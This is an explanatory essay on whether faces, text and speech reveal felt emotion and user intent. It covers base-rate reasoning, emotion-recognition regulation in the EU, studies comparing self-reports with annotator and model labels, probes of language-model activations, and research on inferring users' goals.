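The actors may have felt nothing, and other people decided which emotion they were portraying by reading the scenario. The biker, for example, might reasonably be shocked before he is angry. A portrait photographer may also prefer an unexpected expression to an obvious one, and a still picture doesn't show the timing of a movement. So the study is good evidence that skilled people can convey anger without the standard scowl, but only indirect evidence about the faces of people who are angry.

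A multimodal model, which takes images and text together, can combine a face with a description of the situation, as the third group of volunteers did. It may then agree with human raters much more often than it would from the face alone. A developer who tested it against those raters' labels would still be measuring perceived emotion. The model could match those labels perfectly by learning what people expect a biker to feel about his Harley.

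### More than six expressions

Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner agree with Barrett that six fixed expressions are too few, but they are much more optimistic about what faces reveal. Their semantic space theory places emotions in a space of twenty or more dimensions, where one kind of feeling can shade into another, so a face might express a mixture of awe and surprise. On this account, if people have several ways of expressing anger, a study that counts only the standard one will miss the rest, which may partly explain the low figures in the meta-analyses. Barrett and colleagues themselves cite a study of seven million images from the internet that found five distinct facial configurations associated with anger and 17 with happiness.

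The most relevant evidence for Cowen and Keltner's account comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), because it compares facial movements with what people reported feeling. Participants, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, watched 2,185 evocative videos, and the researchers collected 45,231 facial reactions. They found 21 dimensions of emotion in the self-reports and could predict at least 12 of them from facial movements. Many movements differed in intensity between Japan and the Western countries but accompanied similar feelings. These results are evidence that faces carry information about more kinds of felt emotion than the six on Ekman's list.

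Its usefulness for judging one person is less clear. The researchers also report "massive individual differences in experience", and a pattern that is clear across 45,000 reactions can still leave any single reaction uncertain. Watching videos is also an unusual situation. The viewer has nobody to placate and, because the video is the main thing happening, has fewer unrelated reasons to scowl than in an office.

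A larger and more famous study, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021), used a different criterion, which was whether particular expressions go with particular situations, such as weddings or sporting competitions. The researchers used six million publicly available videos from 144 countries (Google Research, *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, 2021). That was too many faces to code by hand, so they trained a neural network to identify 16 kinds of expression, including amusement, concentration, doubt and triumph. Each kind had distinct associations with a set of contexts, and these associations were 70 per cent preserved across 12 regions of the world.

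News reports often misstated that figure. Big Think, for instance, described it as the share of emotional expressions that cultures have in common. It measures how similar the pattern linking expressions to situations is across regions, not the chance that someone with a triumphant expression feels triumphant. In an article by Anwar for the University of California, Keltner nevertheless presented the results as support for Darwin's theory that facial expressions of emotion are universal.

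Nobody asked the millions of people in the videos what they felt. The network had learned its categories from English speakers in India, who labelled facial movements with English emotion words, as ZME Science reported. It therefore recorded what those raters would probably have seen in each face. Still, the labels matched situations in similar ways in many places, which would have no obvious explanation if they were arbitrary. Faces evidently carry information about a person's situation. The situation often makes a feeling more likely, since people at weddings are presumably happier than average, but the judo winners show that a smile can follow the social situation more closely than the feeling. A guest who smiles for the wedding photographer would strengthen the association between smiles and weddings whether or not she was enjoying herself.

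Other recent work gives some support to both sides. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024) identified 28 patterns of facial movement that people in at least one of six countries associated with distinct emotions. Twelve had directly matching labels in all six countries, and nine more were close or fell short of statistical significance only in Ethiopia. This agreement is substantial, but it again concerns perceived emotion. In September 2026, *More than just smiling* reported 13 distinctive facial patterns across 22 positive emotions. Some pairs of emotions shared a pattern, and five emotions, including admiration, had no specific pattern. Tenderness and triumph shared a smile with wrinkling around the eyes, although they are very different feelings. The study also compared only positive emotions, so it doesn't show how often the same patterns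 occur in people who are polite, nervous or in pain.

More studies of how people produce expressions would help. Nikolic (2026), introducing a journal issue on the subject, observes that research has so far concentrated on how people perceive expressions.

### What a scowl is worth

Suppose that an observer sees a scowl and wants to know whether the person is angry. The numbers here are invented. People scowl in 30 per cent of angry moments and 5 per cent of other moments, and 10 per cent of all moments are angry. In 1,000 moments there will be 100 angry ones, 30 of them with a scowl, and 900 others, 45 of them with a scowl. Only 30 of the 75 scowls come from anger. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

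P(angry | scowl) = (0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.40

The 10 per cent is the base rate, the share of cases in which the condition is present. The result, 40 per cent, is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases in which the condition is present. The scowl is useful evidence because it makes anger four times as likely. But an observer who inferred anger from every scowl would be wrong more often than right, and would also miss 70 of the 100 angry moments.

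The 40 per cent and the 30 per cent are easy to confuse. A diagram in the review by Barrett and colleagues confuses them by defining positive predictive value as the chance that an angry person is scowling, when it is the chance that a scowling person is angry.

Context can change the answer in two ways. It can change how common anger is, and it can change how often people scowl for other reasons:

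| Setting | Moments that are angry | Scowls when angry | Scowls when not angry | Chance that a scowl means anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10% | 30% | 5% | 40% |
| Complaints desk | 40% | 30% | 5% | 80% |
| Quiet office | 2% | 30% | 5% | 11% |
| Quiet office, small print on the screen | 2% | 30% | 20% | 3% |

Angry people scowl equally often in every row of the table, but a scowl probably indicates anger in the first row and almost certainly indicates something else in the last. If a company tested its software at a complaints desk and then sold it to an accountancy firm, most of the alerts at the firm would be false, even if the software detected every scowl correctly. Barrett makes the same point in *Context Reconsidered* with a photograph of Serena Williams after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Her face is easy to misread in close-up, but the full picture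 shows that she is triumphant.

A second sign can help a lot. If people raise their voices in 40 per cent of angry moments and 4 per cent of others, and do so independently of scowling, then a scowl and a raised voice together make anger about 87 per cent likely in the starting example. Barrett and colleagues recommend this kind of research, with many measurements of the same person in many situations. The second sign helps less if both signs share a cause other than anger. For instance, someone trying to hear a phone call in a noisy room may both scowl and shout.

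Published research doesn't supply the numbers for a real version of the table, because most studies don't report how often the expected face appears without the emotion. Software also has to detect the face. In a 2017 competition on everyday images, automated coding was less than 83 per cent accurate, compared with more than 90 per cent in ideal laboratory conditions. Current systems are probably better. But Barrett told Northeastern University that detection and interpretation are separate problems. She argued that companies claiming to detect anger have, at best, algorithms that can probably detect scowling.

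### Microsoft's withdrawal and the EU's ban

Microsoft once relied on Ekman's view to sell emotion detection, describing the emotions its software detected as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions" on its website. In June 2022 the company announced that it would withdraw the Face service features that inferred emotional states or estimated attributes such as age and gender. It cited the lack of scientific consensus on the definition of emotions, the difficulty of generalising across regions and demographic groups, and privacy. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had a year to stop using the features.

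The European Union's AI Act went further and, since February 2025, has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The preamble lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as key shortcomings of these systems, the same three problems Barrett and colleagues identified in 2019. Elsewhere the Act permits emotion recognition but treats it as high-risk. The preamble also distinguishes detecting an obvious expression, such as a frown or a smile, from using it to infer an emotion. Software that only counts smiles is therefore not an emotion recognition system under the Act, although an employer may well infer emotions from the counts.

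The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes data derived from a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as the face or voice. The article containing the ban doesn't mention biometric data, so one could argue that the ban extends to text. The European Commission rejected this reading in its guidelines of February 2025, which apply the definition to the ban. Under the guidelines, the ban covers inferring emotion from the way someone types but not from written text. The guidelines don't bind courts, but for now the ban prevents an employer in the EU from using software to infer from a webcam that an employee is angry. It doesn't prevent the employer from inferring this from the wording of the employee's messages.

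The distinction between text and faces makes some sense for privacy, since people choose their words more deliberately than their facial movements. It has little to do with accuracy, because a system doesn't necessarily infer anger more accurately from text than from a face. An employee can lose a promotion over a mistake in either case.

### From faces to other signs

To infer a state from any sign, whether a scowl, an exclamation mark or a thumbs-down, a developer needs to know how often the sign appears with the state, how often it appears without the state, and how common the state is among the people who will use the system. Even high agreement between observers doesn't provide any of these numbers. Estimating each one requires some evidence of the person's state other than the sign itself.

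The percentages for faces don't carry over to language because, unlike a face, a message can state a feeling. "I'm furious that you deleted my file" names the emotion and its cause. The writer may be joking or exaggerating, but deciding whether to believe a statement is a different task from guessing the emotion behind a muscle movement. Many messages contain no such statement, however. When a user writes "Fine, thanks, that's great" after three failed answers, the reader has to infer the feeling, much as they would from a scowl.

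## Felt and perceived emotion in text and speech

People choose what to convey when they write a message, which they usually don't do when they scowl. Suppose the spreadsheet user is furious after the third failed answer but types "Fine, thanks, that's great" to be polite. The felt emotion is fury, and the expressed emotion, meaning the one the user intends to convey, is mild gratitude. The perceived emotion depends on the reader, who may see gratitude, sarcasm or no particular emotion. A reader who recognises the polite intention has understood the message but doesn't know that the user is furious.

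Most datasets for training and testing emotion software record only perceived emotion. Annotators typically read posts or listen to recordings by strangers and choose labels from a list. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, point out that most datasets of conversations lack self-reports. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, knew of only two audio datasets in which speakers had rated their own valence and activation. Self-reports are presumably rare mainly because they are harder to collect. Anyone can label an old post, but only its writer can say what they felt, and the memory soon fades.

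As with faces, a model can closely match observers' emotion labels for text and speech without tracking what the writers or speakers felt. A few recent studies have therefore compared these labels with what the writers and speakers reported feeling.

### Social media posts

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared how writers and readers label the emotions in social media posts. For the study, 123 American social media users uploaded 729 of their own posts from the previous year. For each post, the writers ticked every emotion they thought it expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the writer in at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task from screenshots.

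Agreement with the authors was poor. Cohen's kappa, computed separately for each emotion, ranged from 0 to 0.45. Li and colleagues also report precision, the share of the readers' labels that matched the author's, and recall, the share of the author's labels that the readers found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Readers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
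| People with the author's background | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People with a different background | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The figures are averages over the emotions, so the last column can't be calculated exactly from the other two. The models found half of the emotions that authors had ticked, while people found fewer than a third. But when the models named an emotion, they were right no more often than people were, and about six in ten of the models' labels were emotions the author hadn't ticked.

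Part of the models' lead probably comes from the scoring, because Li and colleagues decided each group's answer by majority vote. If three people read a happy post and choose joy, excitement and pride respectively, no emotion wins a majority and the group's answer is empty, although each person was roughly right. The models generally agreed with each other more than the people did, so more of their labels won a majority. When scored individually, people who shared the post author's background found 39 per cent of the author's emotions on average.

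The writers ticked the emotions their posts expressed, which isn't quite the same as what they felt. Someone who felt lonely while posting a cheerful holiday photograph could truthfully tick only joy. Readers should find an intended expression easier to recover than a feeling, so the figures probably overstate how well readers recognise felt emotion. Careless answers from the writers have the opposite effect. Some of the writers' labels looked spurious, but Li and colleagues kept them because no outsider can verify what a writer felt.

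Readers did best on posts that named the emotion or came close, with words such as "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on a one-line post that introduced a pet dove with a smiley, for which the owner had selected love, excitement and optimism. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may interpret slang and pictures better, but little in that post suggests optimism. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no difference.

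### Saying "thank you" to a chatbot

The experiment by Labat and colleagues is closer to chatbot use. At Ghent University, 179 people, most of them in their early twenties, each held 12 written customer-service conversations in Dutch with what appeared to be an automatic agent. Hidden human operators wrote the replies and tried to steer each conversation towards a positive, neutral or negative ending. Afterwards, the participants assigned emotion labels to their own messages from their first conversation. Three annotators labelled one conversation from each participant, 838 messages in all.

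Labat and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, but it allows for several raters and several labels per message. Alpha was 0.61 among the annotators and averaged 0.21 between the annotators and the participants.

The gap is easiest to see with gratitude. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on which messages expressed it (kappa 0.96), probably because customers write "thank you". But of the messages that either the participant or an annotator marked as grateful, only 28 per cent were marked by both. In 56 per cent, the annotator saw gratitude and the participant reported none. The reverse happened with fear, relief and admiration, where more than 70 per cent of the labels came from the participant alone.

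The participants were playing customers, and someone pretending to have lost a suitcase has little reason to feel grateful for its return. The annotators had also been trained to use the labels, unlike the participants, which may explain some of the disagreement. For instance, they often marked "desire" in messages whose writers had not reported it. But if annotators mark gratitude whenever they see "thank you", their near-perfect agreement reflects the wording rather than what the writer felt. A company that trained a detector of customer satisfaction on such labels might get one that consistently detects politeness instead.

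### Voices

A voice carries pitch, loudness and pace as well as words, so speech might reveal more of what a person feels than text does. El-Tawil and colleagues tested this by comparing speakers' ratings of themselves with estimates from general-purpose language models and from models trained on observers' ratings of podcast recordings. The speakers' ratings came from two other collections. In MuSE, people spoke without acting for about two minutes at a time and rated their feelings after each monologue. In IEMOCAP, performers acted out conversations, later watched the recordings and rated themselves in clips of about four seconds.

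The figures below are concordance correlations, which reach 1 only if two sets of scores are identical.

| | Activation | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| MuSE, observers and speakers | −0.04 | 0.30 |
| MuSE, best model and speakers | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| IEMOCAP, observers and speakers | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| IEMOCAP, best model and speakers | 0.53 | 0.42 |

On the unacted monologues, one audio model's estimates of activation agreed fairly well with observers' ratings (0.48) but hardly at all with the speakers' own (0.03). The model had learned how stirred up people sound, which in these recordings was almost unrelated to how stirred up they said they were. A single rating for two minutes of speech is a crude measure, and people may find it harder to judge their own activation than to say whether they feel good or bad. But the valence ratings were just as crude, and the models' estimates still agreed with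 them to some extent.

The figures were much higher for the acted recordings, for two possible reasons that can't be separated with these data. Performers make emotions audible on purpose, and when they rate themselves from a recording, they are also observing their own performance. El-Tawil and colleagues think the second reason is the likely explanation. In either case, a developer who validated a product on acted speech would probably get a much better result than the product would achieve with real callers.

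Agreement also depended on how much the topic mattered to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, score the personal significance of each passage from 1 to 5. At level 5, agreement between the same model's valence estimates and the speakers' own ratings was 0.8 in MuSE and 0.7 in IEMOCAP. At level 4, it was 0.49 in MuSE and 0.65 in IEMOCAP. At the two lowest levels, it was near zero in MuSE and about 0.25 in IEMOCAP.

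So when people talk about something that matters to them, their words may be a good guide to how pleasant their feelings are. The size of the effect is uncertain, because MuSE has only 273 monologues to divide among five levels. A concordance correlation also tends to rise when the scores cover a wider range, and the most significant monologues may include both the happiest and the saddest. El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no correlation between significance and valence in MuSE, but happy and sad monologues could both be highly significant and cancel each other out in that correlation. A complaint about part numbers turning into dates would presumably score low on significance.

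### Asking people how they feel

Models do much better when people have been asked to write about their feelings. In *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression*, Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 short essays in which 955 people described whether they had been depressed over the past two weeks. The model estimated each writer's answers to the PHQ-9, a standard nine-item questionnaire on depression symptoms that the writers had also completed. Two psychology experts made the same estimates for 209 of the essays.

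For those 209 people, GPT-4's total scores correlated at 0.81 with the experts' scores and at 0.70 with the writers' own. The experts' scores and those of the newer GPT-5 each correlated with the writers' at 0.68. GPT-4 therefore recovered the writers' answers about as well as the experts did, which is good evidence of validity. Even here, GPT-4 and the experts agreed with each other more than with the writers.

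A correlation can also hide large systematic errors. On the fatigue item, 35 per cent of writers gave themselves the highest score (nearly every day), but GPT-4 gave that score to 0.4 per cent. The sample probably raised the correlation too. About half of the people recruited had reported a diagnosis of major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, so the sample's scores varied more than ordinary users' scores would.

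Across the nine symptoms, GPT-4's estimates correlated with self-report at 0.57 on average when it found an explicit mention of the symptom and at 0.39 when it had to infer the symptom from the rest of the essay. The difference was largest for suicidal thoughts, at 0.75 against 0.21. GPT-4 found explicit mentions of these in under 6 per cent of the essays, although about 40 per cent of the writers reported at least some such thoughts on the questionnaire. This matters for detecting a crisis, because most of the writers who had suicidal thoughts left them out even though they had been invited to write about their depression.

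Asking people how they feel also helps when inferring passing feelings from text. Singh, Varadarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Auto-Encoding and Large Language Model Representations*, collected 10,108 short texts from 120 American service workers, whose phones prompted them three times a day to describe how they were feeling. The workers also rated their valence and activation. Using language models' internal representations of the texts, the researchers predicted these ratings with correlations of up to 0.65 for valence and 0.40 for activation. When they prompted one of the models, Llama 3 8B, for estimates without giving it any examples, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.16. Activation was again harder to predict, but the texts people wrote when asked directly carried some information about it.

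Such texts are easier to interpret because the question directs the writer's attention to the feeling, so the answer is close to a self-report in prose. The writer is also trying to inform the reader, whereas a customer may be trying to stay polite or get a refund. Finally, the text and the questionnaire cover the same feelings over the same period.

An ordinary chat offers none of these advantages. The spreadsheet user's four words are about an answer, and when someone asks for a formula without mentioning sleep or mood, the omission is almost no evidence about either. A developer therefore can't assume that the 0.70 applies to a system that looks for depression in requests for recipes. An assistant could get better evidence by asking users how they are, if they were willing to tell it.

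### What models represent about their users

Singh and colleagues trace this research back to programs that counted emotion words from fixed lists. Researchers can now examine a language model's internal activity as it processes a message. The model turns each word or fragment into a long list of numbers and revises that list at each of its many layers. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. To build one, researchers collect messages with labels, record the model's activity on each message and fit a formula such as

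P(distressed) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of numbers from the model, w is an equally long list of weights, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight. If the formula also predicts the labels of new messages, the model's activity contains easily extracted information about the label.

Models clearly represent emotional language. In *TEMPER* (2026), four models processed maths problems with and without emotional framing. The framing changed their internal activity three to four times as much as a neutral rewording did, and a probe identified the emotional versions almost perfectly. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) found that the same few internal dimensions represented emotion across eight datasets in five languages. But a maths problem can have emotional wording without anyone feeling anything.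 To find out whether the activity tracks felt emotion, researchers need people who report their feelings.

In the first study of *Internal narratives parameterise affective states* (Onysk and Huys, 2025), 704 participants answered open questions about symptoms of depression, such as poor sleep and low energy, and then completed the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model, predicted most of the individual questionnaire scores from the written answers, with correlations between about 0.6 and 0.8. Onysk and Huys then trained a small network to predict the participants' own scores from Gemma's internal activity, and for some symptoms it did almost as well as Gemma. When they shifted the activity in the direction that the network associated with worse symptoms, Gemma's questionnaire answers mostly became more severe.

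These participants, too, were answering direct questions about their symptoms. A second study, with 553 people, comes closer to separating feeling from expression because it deliberately changed people's moods, as Cronbach and Meehl had suggested for testing a measure. Participants listened to cheerful or bleak diary entries and wrote a continuation in the same spirit. The bleak entries left people in a worse mood than the cheerful ones. The network's severity scores for the continuations differed sharply between the groups, but participants had been told to match the diaries, so the scores would have differed whatever they felt.

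Both groups also revised their earlier answers about their own mood and energy to put them in a positive light. The network's scores improved in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The change in mood was modest, so the network may have missed a small effect. Still, the scores in this test were a clearer reflection of what people meant to express than of how they felt.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left a pattern characteristic of that emotion. In conversations where the user and the assistant would be expected to react differently,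 the patterns at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with those just before the reply. The model evidently distinguishes the user's emotion from the one suited to its answer.

The model's emotion patterns don't always represent what the user feels. In one test, a user writes that they feel great, that some Tylenol (paracetamol) has taken all their pain away, and that they want more. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised the stated dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the pattern for "terrified" became stronger, even while the model was still processing the user's words. They interpret this as an assessment of the situation. Such an assessment is probably more useful to the user than an accurate estimate of their good mood, but a monitor that reported a terrified user would be wrong. The patterns also vary with whatever emotion is relevant at each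 point in the text, and don't by themselves track how any one person feels over time.

### Labels and use

A probe inherits the flaws of its labels. If annotators mark every "thank you" as gratitude, a probe trained on their labels will detect the model activity that corresponds to "thank you". It will then appear to work when tested on more labels from the same annotators. The probe will also avoid the variation between runs found in the call-centre study, but that doesn't make it valid.

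Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026), in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, trained probes for users' distress on conversations that another language model had labelled as showing no distress, mild distress, or moderate or worse distress. The probes reproduced these labels fairly well, with an F1 of about 0.76. But the model they examined rarely treated a user as free of distress, which Star and colleagues describe as a systematic upward bias. They say agreement with human judgements is the wrong test for their purpose, because they wanted to know what the model itself treats as distress. That aim is reasonable, but "distress" then refers to a property of the model, and a developer who used the same probe to monitor users would have to validate it again for that use.

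Training a probe on people's own reports, as Onysk and Huys did, removes the annotators' errors, but the probe can still pick up traits that correlate with the reported emotion. Star and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from models' internal activity during a conversation. If poorer people in the training sample reported more distress on average, a probe could be more accurate partly because it detected poverty. It would then overestimate distress in contented users who are poor and underestimate it in desperate users who are wealthy.

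The other limit is that a model may not use information that a probe can extract. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), probes identified the emotion in users' messages more accurately than the models did when asked directly, though the gap narrowed in larger models. The paper attributes this gap to the models containing more emotional information than their answers show. Some of the gap may come from training, since the probes were trained on labelled examples and the models answered without any. If the paper's explanation is right, though, the models had information about the user's emotion that they didn't use even when asked to name that emotion.

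A link between a probe's output and a model's behaviour doesn't show that the model is responding to its own estimate of the user's distress. Star and colleagues split 472 Reddit posts into short messages, sent them one at a time to Llama 3.1 8B and coded the replies. The model taught the user something, such as a fact or a skill, in 36 per cent of its replies when the probe detected no distress, but in only 8 per cent when it detected moderate or worse distress. The model's estimate of distress may have caused the difference. But people who write in despair may also ask fewer questions that call for an explanation, in which case their wording would explain both the probe's score and the reply. Star and colleagues warn that a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model relies on the information the probe uses.

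Changing the model's activations directly is a better test. Onysk and Huys did this for answers to a questionnaire. Sofroniew and colleagues did it for Claude's choices between activities, and found that adding the pattern for "blissful" to the model's representation of an activity made the model more likely to prefer it. The equivalent for a chat assistant would be to alter whatever activations represent the user's distress, without changing the user's words, and see whether the reply changes.

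If it did, the assistant would be using the signal, but the signal could still be wrong. For example, an assistant might become gentler with everyone who writes "I'm dying", including people laughing at a video.

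## What a user wants and intends

Someone who types "I'm dying" about a funny video means that the video is funny, and most readers who have seen it will understand that. They may still not know what the writer wants from an assistant, which could be another video or just company. Researchers and developers use "intent" for what a person means, what they want, and whether they are planning something harmful.

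### Meaning, goal and harm

Suppose a woman asks an assistant, "How do I find out where my husband's phone is right now?" Any fluent reader would agree that the question means she wants a way to locate a phone, but her goal is unclear. He may have lost the phone, he may be late driving home through a storm, or she may suspect an affair. It is also unclear whether an answer would help her harm anyone, and knowing her goal wouldn't always settle that. A woman hiding from a violent husband and a woman who controls her husband's every movement could both want to know where he is.

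Each of these needs a different criterion. Meaning depends largely on shared conventions of language, so agreement among outside readers is much better evidence of meaning than of felt emotion. The user is usually the best source on their own goal, but their word is less reliable on whether they intend harm.

Models may understand what users mean better than their replies suggest. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) compared pairs of messages in which the user was either sharing something or wanted a critical assessment of it. Both messages in a pair ended with the same words, in which the user presented an object and said it now worked, so only the opening showed what the user wanted. The models represented this difference internally more reliably than they acted on it.

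### Why behaviour doesn't settle the goal

An assistant could try to infer a user's goals from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this requires assumptions that don't come from the behaviour itself.

Their first premise is that behaviour results from what a person prefers together with how the person chooses. They represent preferences by a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation. A "planner" p turns those preferences into actions, and it includes any haste, bias or forgetfulness. Together they produce the policy π, which is everything the person would do in every situation:

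p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann then suppose that an observer knows π perfectly. Watching the person for longer can't help, because the observer can already predict every action. The observer still has to divide π into p and R, and any R fits π when paired with a suitable p.

In a hypothetical case, a tired student asks an assistant at one in the morning for a finished essay instead of an outline. The essay would give the student 4 units of sleep and no learning, while the outline would give 1 unit of sleep and 6 of learning. The table shows four explanations of the same request.

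| What the student prefers | How the student chooses | Score for essay | Score for outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep and learning equally | Picks the highest score, but tiredness cuts the weight of learning to a third | 4 | 3 |
| Sleep, with learning worth a third as much | Picks the highest score | 4 | 3 |
| To avoid sleep and, a third as strongly, learning | Picks the lowest score | −4 | −3 |
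| Nothing | Asks for finished essays out of habit | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the student is making a mistake, because if they weren't tired, the outline would score 7 and the essay 4. In the second row, the student most wants the essay. In the third, the student wants the opposite of what the essay provides and reliably chooses badly. An assistant that saw only the request couldn't tell these students apart, although each would benefit from a different reply.

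The next premise concerns simplicity. Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By that measure, the explanation that the student wants nothing is very simple, since its program needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra symbols. A realistic account would probably be longer, because it would have to specify how much tiredness distorts the student's choices, at what hours and for which subjects. Even between the first two rows, the explanation that the student cares little about learning is simpler, because it doesn't need to mention tiredness.

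The claim that realistic accounts are longer is the weakest part of the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. A complicated explanation can still be the shortest one available. Laws and starting conditions presumably describe the history of the universe much more compactly than a list of events does, and goals and biases might do the same for human behaviour. This objection doesn't remove the third row, however. A program that picks the lowest score is about as long as one that picks the highest, so simplicity barely distinguishes a set of preferences from its opposite.

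More evidence about the student would help only if the assistant also made a judgement about which request to trust. If the same student asks for outlines in the afternoon, tiredness may be distorting the choice at night, or the student may simply value sleep more at night. To call the night-time request a mistake, the assistant has to assume that the student is a better judge of what they want when rested.

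### Shared assumptions and plain statements

People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Nobody seriously believes, for example, that the student hates both sleep and learning. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people share "normative assumptions" about what others probably want and what counts as a reasonable choice. A language model has presumably absorbed many of these assumptions from human writing. The student can also narrow the possibilities by adding, "I do want to understand this, but I'm exhausted."

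This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that goals are unknowable, but it concedes the main point that the behaviour alone was not enough. The assumptions can also be wrong about a particular person. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an experiment in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Even the student's statement is behaviour. Taking it at face value means assuming that people usually say what they want, but a student might claim to care about history only to seem diligent.

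Several studies suggest that people describe their own preferences imperfectly. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting help, although it barely predicted their choices. The best predictor was the effort a task required, with a correlation of about 0.6, and people ranked it only slightly below urgency (an average rank of 2.18, compared with 2.06). In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI system more effectively through choices than through written instructions, but often didn't recognise which method worked better for them.

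Training an assistant to ignore what people say and learn only from what they choose is risky. An assistant that learned only from the choices the student made at one in the morning would become very good at supplying finished essays, whatever the student had said they wanted.

Specific requests seem to reveal more about what users want than general priorities do. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said they valued in AI responses with their ratings of 29,347 responses. People who prioritised a quality tended to prefer models that others saw as strong on it. But they did not prefer responses that scored higher on text-based measures of that quality, perhaps because the measures missed what people meant by it. Written feedback was a better guide. Length had less effect on the ratings of people who had asked for shorter answers, even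 if they had asked in a previous conversation.

### Inferred goals and real users

Researchers can avoid the problem of self-report by assigning the goals themselves. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave language models a simulated person's plan for a task and some of the person's goals, and the models had to identify the rest. The best results came from Qwen3.5-27B on planetary rover problems, where it found 75 per cent of the hidden goals but identified exactly the full set in only 56 per cent of cases. On satellite problems, it found 55 per cent of the hidden goals and exactly the full set in 15 per cent of cases. A system that acts on most of a person's goals can still do something the person would hate. None of the models asked questions unless instructed to. Asking greatly improved performance in some domains, but the answers came from another model that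 knew all the goals.

Real users are harder to predict. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) describes MyScholarQA, a research assistant that infers a scientist's interests from a handful of papers. It then proposes ways to tailor an answer, such as adding a section on a particular method, and writes a report. It did well in tests with simulated users and model judges. Balepur and colleagues then watched 21 computer scientists use it for 90 minutes each, with their own papers and questions.

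The participants were satisfied with 73 per cent of what they reviewed. Their complaints included nine common flaws that the earlier tests had missed. For example, some profiles treated a feature of one paper as true of the researcher in general, and some proposed changes strayed from the question. Balepur and colleagues tested whether a model could have predicted these reactions. They matched each disliked output with two that the same person had liked, one of them similar in style. Four model judges received the same context as the user, six worked examples and a definition of the flaw. None did significantly better than always guessing "liked", the more common answer.

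That result is stronger evidence against replacing users with model judges than against inference in general. Always guessing "liked" is right two times in three. A judge that correctly identified 60 per cent of the disliked outputs and 70 per cent of the liked ones would also be right two times in three, since (0.6 + 2 × 0.7) / 3 = 0.67, even though its verdicts carried some information. Small samples also make a modest advantage hard to detect, and Balepur and colleagues allow that other prompts or judges might do better. But a developer who relied on such a judge would learn little about whether a particular user had got what they wanted. Tests against real users are also rare. Of 31 papers on personalisation at a leading language-technology conference in 2025, only two included studies with real end users.

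### When a question helps

An assistant can ask the user instead of guessing, but most models seldom do. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked important information. When they removed details from complete requests, seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a question in fewer than 11 per cent of even the vaguest cases. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, yet rarely asked for clarification when they had to answer it, so failing to notice the gap is probably not the main reason they don't ask.

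Telling a model to ask more questions isn't a good solution. When Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-27B, it asked about 47 per cent of the vaguest requests, up from 2 per cent, but also about 43 per cent of the complete ones. Training that rewarded useful questions worked much better: the model asked about 91 per cent of the vaguest requests and 5 per cent of the complete ones. But the users in these tests were simulated and always gave a relevant answer to a relevant question. Real users may not know the answer, or may object to the interruption. Scientists whom Balepur and colleagues surveyed disliked having to explain their needs again for every query.

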